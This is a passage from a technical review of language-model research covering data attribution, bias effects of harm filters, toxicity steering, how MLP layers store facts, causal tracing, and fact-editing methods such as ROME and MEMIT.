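Swapping and reweighting both start from a guess about which text matters. Data attribution tries to calculate it. The direct way to learn whether a document makes "she" more likely after "The nurse said that" is to delete it, retrain the model and compare. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

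Here z is the deleted document, n is the number of training documents, and L(test) is the loss on the continuation "she". The training gradient ∇L(z) lists how the document's loss would change with each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Removing the document would shift the trained parameters by roughly H⁻¹∇L(z)/n, with larger shifts in directions where the loss curves less. Multiplying this shift by the test gradient, ∇L(test), gives the change in the test loss. If the result is positive, deleting the document would make "she" harder to predict, so the document supports the association.

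With a single parameter, a test gradient of 0.6, a curvature of 2 and a training gradient of 0.5, the product is 0.6 × 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.15. Dividing this by 1,000 documents gives a change of 0.00015.

H is too large to store for large models. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at two bytes each. Practical methods approximate it, for instance by treating layers as independent of one another. These methods still require a gradient for every document they score, and computing gradients for the whole corpus takes about as much compute as training on it once more. Researchers therefore tend to score a preselected sample, and can miss relevant documents outside it.

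The approximation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large models well before that. It is meant only for small changes to the training data. If thousands of documents contain the same association, deleting any one of them changes little because the model still learns it from the others, so adding up their small scores can give a very inaccurate estimate of the effect of deleting them all.

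Attribution has worked on smaller problems. IBM Research's *Debugging foundation models for bias* describes FairIJ, a 2022 method that uses a related technique, the infinitesimal jackknife, to find a few hundred training points that make a classifier unfair. FairIJ discounts those points without retraining, and on a salary-prediction task it gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than several other methods. A stereotype learned from a pretraining corpus probably doesn't come from so few points. Biderman and colleagues suggested using influence functions to trace bias in Pythia but left that to later work.

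### Whom harm-reduction filters remove

Developers more often delete text that a filter labels as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured which people are mentioned in the text that such filters remove. They took five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and linked the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people with recorded gender and origin. The average sample contained 128,025 mentions of these people, and about 21% of the mentions were of women. Their results count minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as "post-colonial".

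They then ran seven filters and counted the share of mentions that each one removed:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for the C4 corpus | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (hate-speech classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
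| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Under each of the five harm filters, a group of women loses the most. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering makes women's underrepresentation worse, but the effect in these samples is small. Even the C4 word list, the harshest of the five, lowers women's share of the mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The effect may be larger in practice, because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the list to single sentences, while the builders of C4 dropped every document that contained a listed word.

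The kind of text that filtering removes may matter more than the amount. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whom the harm filters removed, but it was not among the five most common before filtering. The filters also differ in what they classify as harmful, with profanity-check flagging only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

The two similarity filters, which keep text that resembles a "high-quality" source, remove more text about men than about women, but they are poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia version kept over 90% of the sentences the other filters flagged, and the OpenWebText version kept 69%.

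The study counts mentions of people well known enough to have a database entry, so it cannot measure how much text by members of these groups filtering removes. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit of C4 which found that little English text from American minority communities, or from countries such as India and Nigeria, remained after filtering.

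### Toxic text and steerability

Longpre and colleagues also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with different amounts of toxic text removed. With heavier filtering, the models wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning for that task. The strictest filter removed 39% of the corpus and lowered question-answering accuracy by an average of 2.7%. That drop may be due to the smaller corpus, but corpus size cannot explain why removing the *least* toxic 8% of documents raised accuracy by 1.7% and gave the best results at recognising toxicity.

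A model that recognises toxicity well may also be easier to move away from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They then steered the models. In 30 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention layers, they located a direction that separates toxic from harmless text and shifted the model's internal state along it while it wrote. The first two score columns show toxicity on two sets of prompts, from 0 to 100. The last shows prediction loss on ordinary text, which rises as steering damages the model:

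| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data is more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it is much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen and somewhat less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The fairest comparison is between settings that do similar damage to the models, such as strong steering of the clean model (a loss of 2.88) and medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85). At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

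The benefit also appeared with direct preference optimisation, a common form of post-training on pairs of better and worse responses. After this training, the clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.45. With supervised fine-tuning, the benefit was less than two points. Toxicity after steering was lowest at about 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that.

Li and colleagues explain this by the same shortage of separate internal directions that Smith and colleagues suggested for facts, which makes some concepts overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other:

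entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v is a direction of length one, so the value runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same direction). In a toy transformer with 12 patterns to store and only four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as its share of the data grew. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, and steering away from it will damage them as well. The toy model supports this explanation. In the language models, Li and colleagues found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal states of a model trained with 4chan text, but the study did not measure entanglement in these models.

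O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reply that the outcome depends on what the developer removes. They filtered texts related to biological weapons out of a pretraining corpus, and their models still lacked this knowledge even after extensive further training. They hypothesize that a filter can keep out precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, whereas toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge and that a model can pick up from many sources. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of content in the same model with the same filter and attacks.

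Stereotypes, like toxicity, seem hard to remove by deleting documents. The association between "nurse" and "she" appears throughout ordinary, inoffensive text, so there is no small set of documents to delete. Adding or swapping examples is more suitable because the model then trains on counterexamples.

### Does the diagnosis predict which change will work?

Changing the training data works best when a bias is traced to a specific count in the data and the intervention changes that count. Pronouns and occupations are the clearest case. In both Pythia and the BabyLMs, altering the gendered words moved bias in the expected direction, and the BabyLM comparison run rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But nobody predicted from the corpus how large the change would be, or that the largest Pythia model would overshoot.

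Broad labels such as "toxic" or "high-quality" predict much less about how changing the data will affect a model. Deleting the toxic sentences in the BabyLM corpus and rewriting them each brought the measured toxicity close to zero, but only deletion reduced bias much. Longpre and colleagues tested a quality classifier that ranked books among the best text and academic and biomedical writing among the worst. Yet at its mildest setting, a filter based on this classifier raised accuracy on academic and biomedical questions by more than 6% and lowered accuracy on questions about books by 2.2%. Models also wrote more toxic text when the filter removed the lowest-quality documents, and when a reversed filter removed the highest-quality ones. The inconsistent bias scores of the 25 data recipes that Yahia and colleagues compared fit the same pattern.

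A corpus diagnosis is therefore a good way to choose which data changes to try, but developers still have to test those changes, both before and after post-training. In the 4chan experiment, the clean base model did better on both toxicity tests, so a developer who tested only the base models would have chosen the one that was harder to correct.

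## How transformers store facts

Developers who can't retrain a model have to change its weights directly, which is easier if they know how the weights store facts. In the standard account, an MLP layer contains a look-up memory that takes in a vector representing a subject and returns one representing facts about it.

### The MLP layer as a memory

In the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", attention has already gathered information from the whole name by the last token of "Space Needle". The vector at that position can therefore represent the landmark and not just a needle. From this vector, x, the MLP layer computes a key k and then a value v:

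k = σ(W_in x)

v = Wk

Here W_in is the layer's first matrix, σ is the function applied after it, and W is the output matrix. The layer adds v to the residual stream, and attention layers in later blocks carry the information to the token "of", where the model produces its answer.

Each entry of the key is the activation of one neuron, and each neuron has its own column in W. The value is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

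v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₘwₘ

The simplest way to store a fact in such a layer would be to dedicate a neuron to it. The neuron would be active only for the Space Needle, and its column would make "Seattle" more likely.

W can also store many facts without reserving a neuron for any of them. Meng and colleagues view it in this way, as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. In the simplest version, one multiplies each fact's value by its key and adds up the resulting matrices:

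W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Suppose k₁ represents the Space Needle and v₁ Seattle, while k₂ represents the Eiffel Tower and v₂ Paris. All four vectors have length one, and the two values are at right angles. If the keys are also at right angles, Wk₁ is exactly v₁. If the keys overlap slightly, with a dot product of 0.1, Wk₁ is v₁ + 0.1v₂. The dot product of this output with each city's value is 1 for Seattle and 0.1 for Paris, so the answer is still right. But if the memory also held eleven more Paris landmarks whose keys each overlapped with k₁ by the same amount, Paris would score 1.2 and the answer would be wrong. Smith and colleagues suggested that this kind of interference is one reason models recall rare facts poorly. Interference also means that changing W for one landmark can alter the answers for others.

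Because the key represents the subject, a stored fact has a direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

### Knowledge neurons

In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed the key-value interpretation of MLP layers and applied it to individual neurons. In 2022, Dai and colleagues searched BERT for "knowledge neurons", the neurons that express a particular fact. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the correct answer. To check their selection, they turned the chosen neurons' activations up or down and observed whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly.

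This check shows that the neurons influence the answer, but not that they contain the whole fact or nothing else. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by rewriting the weights attached to these neurons. Meng and colleagues tested that method by trying to insert false facts into GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the edit, the model preferred the false answer to the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before it. Their own method, ROME, which treats W as one shared memory, reached 100%. Some of the difference may come from applying a method designed for BERT to another kind of model, but the result is still evidence against the idea that a few neurons hold a fact.

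### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for facts by layer and token position instead. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's information about the subject and then tests which internal states are enough to bring the answer back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The procedure has three runs:

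1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and a program records every internal state. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" before they enter the first block. The rest of the prompt is intact, so the model can still tell that it should name a city, but the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
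3. In the restoration run, the program adds the same noise but overwrites the state at one position and layer with the copy from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual. The program repeats this for every position and layer.

The tracing effect is the probability that the restored state brings back:

tracing effect = p(Seattle | noised subject, restored state) − p(Seattle | noised subject)

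If restoring some state raised the probability to 0.4, for example, its effect would be 0.4 − 0.001 = 0.399. Hase and colleagues also divide the effect by the whole drop in probability, which is 0.922 here. A score of 0 then means that restoring the state had no effect, and 1 means that it brought the probability all the way back to its original value. This state would score 0.43.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single point, the last token of the subject at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The effect in the middle layers at the last subject token was a new finding.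 Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

To test whether the MLP layers are needed at this token, a further experiment again restored a clean state at one layer but held the token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values had no comparable effect. Producing the answer from a clean early state therefore depends on the MLP layers above it, and most of that MLP computation is complete by the higher layers.

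From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the model recalls facts in the MLP layers of the middle blocks, while it processes the last token of the subject. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold any fact, and cited work in which changing the order of a transformer's layers made little difference. Hase and colleagues cite contrary work in which swapping layers arbitrarily badly damaged a model. If the order matters that much, a fact probably can't be stored equally well in any of these layers.

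### Where information passes and where it is stored

Causal tracing copies activations, which exist only while the model processes a prompt, whereas the fact is stored in the weights. A clean residual stream at layer 15 contains whatever the first 15 layers have added to it, so restoring it would bring back "Seattle" even if every relevant weight were in layers 1 to 10. Hase and colleagues therefore take tracing as evidence about which representations carry factual information, and treat which layer is best to edit as a separate question.

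Results also vary a good deal from fact to fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For many facts, the effect was strongest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the early-to-middle layers where the average effect peaks. Restoring a single MLP output often does little, so researchers restore the outputs of several neighbouring layers together, ten in the Space Needle example and five in most of Hase and colleagues' experiments. A peak in the results therefore usually identifies a range of layers rather than a single one.

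A restoration run also shows only that a state is sufficient to recover some of the answer, not that it is necessary. If two layers each supply "Seattle", restoring either one may recover the answer, even though the model could have produced it using the other.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for a minimal set of layers that must process an entity before the model can produce a given attribute. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the layers in such a set were often not adjacent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fact is stored in one block of middle layers. It fits better with MIT's *Large language models use a surprisingly simple mechanism*, which says that as a model learns more about a subject, such as Miles Davis, it stores the additional facts across multiple layers.

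### The steps of recall

Word order explains why so much happens at the last token of the subject's name. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", that token is "le". Attention carries information only forward, so the MLP layers at "le" receive nothing from "is in the city of". Their output can't depend on whether the prompt is about the tower's city, height or architect. To supply the answer, they have to add many attributes of the Space Needle at once.

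*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) gives a fuller account. Early MLP layers add many related attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation, in this case being in a city, passes to the last position in the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then use the relation to select the matching attribute from the subject's vector and copy it to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

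A wrong answer can therefore arise because the MLP layers never added "Seattle", or because they added it and the attention heads extracted something else. Rewriting an MLP layer addresses the first fault more directly than the second. Geva and colleagues also found that the attention heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites work suggesting that attention layers store some factual knowledge, so the MLP layers may not be the only place where facts are stored.

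All this evidence concerns facts that fit into a triple. Meng and colleagues did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and a laboratory procedure involves all three.

### How many facts fit

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia et al., 2025) defines a fact set as a table that assigns one value to each key, such as a capital to each country. An MLP stores the fact set if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other. This is the same comparison made between Seattle and Paris above.

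Counting the possible tables gives a minimum size for the MLP. With a million subjects and a thousand possible answers for each, there are 1,000 to the power of 1,000,000 tables. Specifying one takes about ten bits per subject, or ten million bits in all. If each parameter could hold two bits, the MLP would need at least five million parameters, regardless of its design. In general, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Dugan and colleagues cite several studies which found that trained language models store facts at this optimal rate, up to a constant factor.

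Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, showed how an MLP can achieve this. Their construction with W parameters (W is now a number, not the output matrix) stores on the order of W/log W facts. It has the form

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A and G contain random numbers. Garcia and colleagues compute B directly from the facts, with no training, by multiplying each value by its transformed key and adding up the results, as in the simple memory above.

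The transformation reduces interference by approximately squaring the overlap between keys, so an overlap of 0.1 becomes about 0.01. The twelve Paris landmarks then add only about 0.12 to the score for Paris, instead of 1.2, which leaves it well below the score for Seattle.

Garcia and colleagues call the gap between the correct score and a wrong one the margin. When keys and values point evenly in all directions, the smallest margin is at least

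1 − C√(F log F / (md))

where F is the number of facts, m is the number of neurons, d is the length of the vectors that enter and leave the layer, and C is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the correct fact, and the other term is the interference from all the rest. The three matrices have 3md entries in total, so the margin stays positive as long as F log F grows no faster than the number of parameters. That gives the figure of W/log W. In real models, keys and values cluster together, and the general version of the formula includes penalties for this.

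A layer with one neuron per fact is much less efficient. Its m neurons store m facts, using 3d parameters for each, or 12,288 when d is 4,096. In the construction, the number of facts grows with md/log F, so it stores roughly d/log F times as many. With the same d and a million facts, this is a factor of about 300, though the constant omitted from the formula could change it considerably. Huang and colleagues use an even less efficient memory because it is easy to analyse. It has three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer, so 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers require three million neurons.

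If trained models store facts at the optimal rate, most facts cannot have a neuron of their own. But the construction only proves that such dense storage is possible, and gradient descent may achieve it in another way. Dugan and colleagues had already reached the optimal rate for some kinds of values with a different design. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) explains that this design works because an MLP doesn't have to produce the exact value vector, only one closer to the right value than to the others. About log F numbers are enough to tell F values apart, so most of the MLP can compute a short code for the answer, and a final matrix can expand the code to full length.

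A layer near its limit is also less useful inside a transformer. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained fact-storing MLPs into a small transformer and gave it prompts in which irrelevant tokens surrounded the key. On clean keys, an MLP gave only correct answers as soon as its smallest margin was above zero. The transformer was less accurate than the MLP until the margin was well above zero, because attention delivered a slightly distorted key. Rewording a question may distort the key in a similar way, so a model could get a fact with a small margin wrong in some phrasings.

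### Shared neurons with readable meanings

Facts may be readable from neurons even when they are spread over many of them. For some years, most interpretability researchers doubted this because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Many turned to sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so the extra network may be unnecessary.

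*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. Since a neuron only adds multiples of its own column, its contribution can be consistent even when its triggers look unrelated. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds the token "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

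In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

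This is compatible with the capacity results. A neuron that adds "John" can help with every fact whose answer contains the name, and a single fact can combine many such contributions. This sharing also suggests why facts are hard to remove one at a time. Switching off the "John" neuron would weaken an unrelated answer about password cracking, while other neurons might still supply enough for the model to name the Gospel's author.

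In Garcia and colleagues' construction, by contrast, A and G are random, so there is no reason for any one neuron to have a meaning that a person could describe. The construction explains how a layer can hold so many facts, but it probably doesn't accurately describe what individual neurons in a trained model do.

"Sparse" can still mean hundreds of neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP sub-networks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. That left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer for each token. Most of the neurons they studied had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.

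*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Although these figures describe prediction in general and not the recall of facts, they suggest that tracing a fact through a larger model will mean examining more neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

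### Speech models

Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on Qwen2-Audio, which passes speech through an audio encoder and then a language model. They converted written prompts to synthetic speech and kept 350 that the model completed correctly. Sound doesn't divide into tokens, so they used alignment software to find when the speaker says the subject's name, such as "Metropolitan France", and added noise only to that stretch.

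Some of the findings from text models also held here. Among the MLP layers, those in the middle of the language model had the largest effects, while the attention layers had smaller effects spread over many layers. But restoring late layers of the audio encoder also recovered much of the answer, and on one of the two datasets the first word of the subject mattered more than the last. This may be because an audio encoder, unlike GPT, can use later sounds when it processes earlier ones, so the first word's representation may reflect the whole name.

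Chung and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the language model jointly encode factual knowledge. The tracing results alone don't establish this, because Chung and colleagues added the noise at the start of the encoder. Restoring a late encoder layer gives the language model a clear version of the name "Metropolitan France", from which it could supply "Paris" using its own weights. So the encoder would show a strong tracing effect even if it had learned only to recognise the words.

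## Rewriting a stored fact

An MLP layer's output matrix W turns a subject's key into a value. To change what a model answers about the subject, one can alter W so that the same key produces a different value. The main locate-then-edit methods all work this way. They choose layers with the help of causal tracing and calculate the change to W from a formula, without further training. They differ mainly in how they limit the effect on everything else in W.

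### ROME: one fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) together with their tracing experiments. To store the new fact that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME needs a key k that stands for the Space Needle and a value v that makes the model answer "Paris".

To find the key, a program runs the model on text that ends with the name and records the vector that enters W at the name's last token. The preceding words affect this vector slightly, so the program averages it over 50 texts with random openings of 2 to 10 tokens.

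Finding the value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector means "in Paris". The program freezes the model's weights, replaces the layer's output at the name's last token with a trial vector z, and adjusts z by gradient descent to minimise

−log p(Paris | prompt, z) + KL divergence on "The Space Needle is a"

The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second grows as the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" move away from the original ones. This penalizes a z that produces "Paris" by making the model represent the tower as a different kind of thing. The z with the lowest total is used as v.

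The edited matrix Ŵ must satisfy Ŵk = v, but many matrices do. ROME picks the one that best preserves what W already stores. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values, and assume that training has made W the best least-squares fit between them, so that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. ROME then solves

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

Introducing a Lagrange multiplier Λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

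ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Write C for KKᵀ, the uncentred covariance of ordinary keys. Subtracting the equation for W leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so the change to the matrix is Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Since Ŵk has to equal v, Λ must be (v − Wk)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). The result is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The column v − Wk is the gap between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, divided by kᵀC⁻¹k, determines how much of that gap is added to the output for any key, and for k itself the whole gap is added. The update is this column times this row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. Nobody can list a model's real stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C once from a sample of Wikipedia text and reuse it for every edit.

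### The formula on a small matrix

Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, with k = (1,0) and v = (0,2). Before the edit, Wk is (1,0), so the gap v − Wk is (−1,2). C⁻¹k is (1,0) and the denominator is 1. The change, written row by row, is [[−1,0],[2,0]], and the edited matrix is [[0,0],[2,1]].

This matrix sends k to (0,2), as intended. The key (0,1) is at right angles to k and still returns (0,1). But a related key, q = (0.6,0.8), has a dot product of 0.6 with k, so the edit adds 0.6 of the gap to its output. That changes the output from (0.6,0.8) to (0,2), the same as for k. If k stands for the Space Needle and q for another Seattle landmark, the edit has changed the stored location of both to Paris.

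A more realistic C reduces this spillover. Suppose q appears nine more times in the sample of ordinary keys, so that C = I + 9qqᵀ. The row then becomes roughly (1, −0.64), and q receives only 0.09 of the gap, which moves its output to (0.51, 0.98). However, (0,1), which the first edit did not change, now returns (0.64, −0.28). Using this C therefore shifts the damage towards keys that rarely appear in the sample.

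### Scores and datasets

In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) call an edit reliable if it works, general if it extends to rewordings, and local if it leaves unrelated answers unchanged. Papers score these properties most often under the names success or efficacy, paraphrase or generalisation, and locality or specificity.

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test them. Its 21,919 records each propose a false fact, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Unedited models give these facts low probabilities, so a high score can't come from something the model already believed. The three scores are percentages:

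- **Success** is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one.
- **Paraphrase** makes the same comparison on rewordings, with two per record.
- **Neighbourhood** uses prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is correct, and counts how often it remains more probable than the new one.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so one low score pulls it down sharply. CounterFact also scores generated text for fluency, which falls when the model repeats itself, and for consistency, which measures how closely the model's text about the subject resembles reference texts that fit the new fact.

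The other standard dataset, ZsRE, consists of questions with real answers. Its success test is stricter, since the new answer has to be the model's top prediction, but its locality test uses randomly chosen facts, which an edit is unlikely to disturb. Seven editing methods that Meng and colleagues tried on GPT-2 XL scored between 23.2 and 24.9 for locality, and the unedited model scored 24.2.

CounterFact separates the methods much better. These are Meng and colleagues' results for single edits to GPT-2 XL. MEND is a learned editor, which uses small trained networks to produce the edit:

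| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Nearly every method can make a model repeat the new answer, but only ROME got the model to give that answer to reworded prompts without also changing its answers about many similar subjects. After the edit about Curie, for instance, the model edited with MEND also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine, while ROME's did not. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models with 50 such edits. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning but somewhat less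 fluent, a loss that the automatic fluency score had not shown.

### MEMIT: many facts across several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its edits interfere with one another as they accumulate. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied ROME to GPT-J 10,000 times in a row. The scores for success, paraphrase and neighbourhood were all about 50. Each score compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge and ranked the answers at random would also score 50 on all three. The scores therefore don't show that half the edits worked.

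Their own method, MEMIT, solves for a whole batch together. Put the new keys into a matrix K₁ and the new values into V₁. MEMIT minimises the total squared error on old and new facts:

‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

Here K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values. As before, assume that W already fits the old facts as well as possible. Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the equation for W gives the change

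Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ contains the gap for every new fact and C₀ stands for K₀K₀ᵀ. Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ by multiplying the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys by a constant, typically 15,000. The constant works like a count of old facts. Raising it protects them more, but the new facts then fit less exactly.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, to preserve old associations while memorising new ones. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error. In the 2×2 example with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT moves the output for k only halfway to its new value, so k returns (0.5,1) instead of (0,2). This may be why ROME's edits held up better under rewording when there were few of them.

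MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less damage. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at the subject's last token after layer 8. It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and that target, reruns the model, changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. It has to rerun the model each time because changing one layer alters the keys in the layers above.

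After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for success, 88.6 for paraphrase and 73.7 for neighbourhood, compared with a neighbourhood score of 83.5 for the unedited model. The edits took about seven and a half hours, or under three seconds per fact. MEMIT made these edits in one batch, but when *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied it to one fact after another, the neighbourhood score declined continuously.

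### One key for every relation

Both methods take their key from the subject's name, which comes before the relation in these prompts, so "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was designed by" use the same key and get the same new value. ROME's extra prompt, "The Space Needle is a", guards against only some of the side effects.

In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that they had edited with MEMIT. The models favoured the newly inserted answer in 70 to 75% of cases when a prompt asked about a different relation of the edited subject, but in only 18 to 21% when it asked about the same relation of another subject. CounterFact's neighbourhood score covers only the second kind of prompt, so an edit can score well and still damage other facts about its own subject. In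 ordinary chat, though, the edited models often used a new fact correctly when answering complex questions, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the models' general ability to combine facts.

The shared key also makes it hard to change two facts about one subject, since one key would have to return two values. A later variant of MEMIT attempts such joint edits by searching for a single value that yields both answers. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si et al., 2026) tested it on 200 samples in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that the edits worked in their original wording but often failed when the prompt was a question or an instruction. Rewording the prompt moved the output by about 26 units. After a joint edit, the value could move by only about 23 units before the model lost the new answer, compared with about 93 after a single edit.

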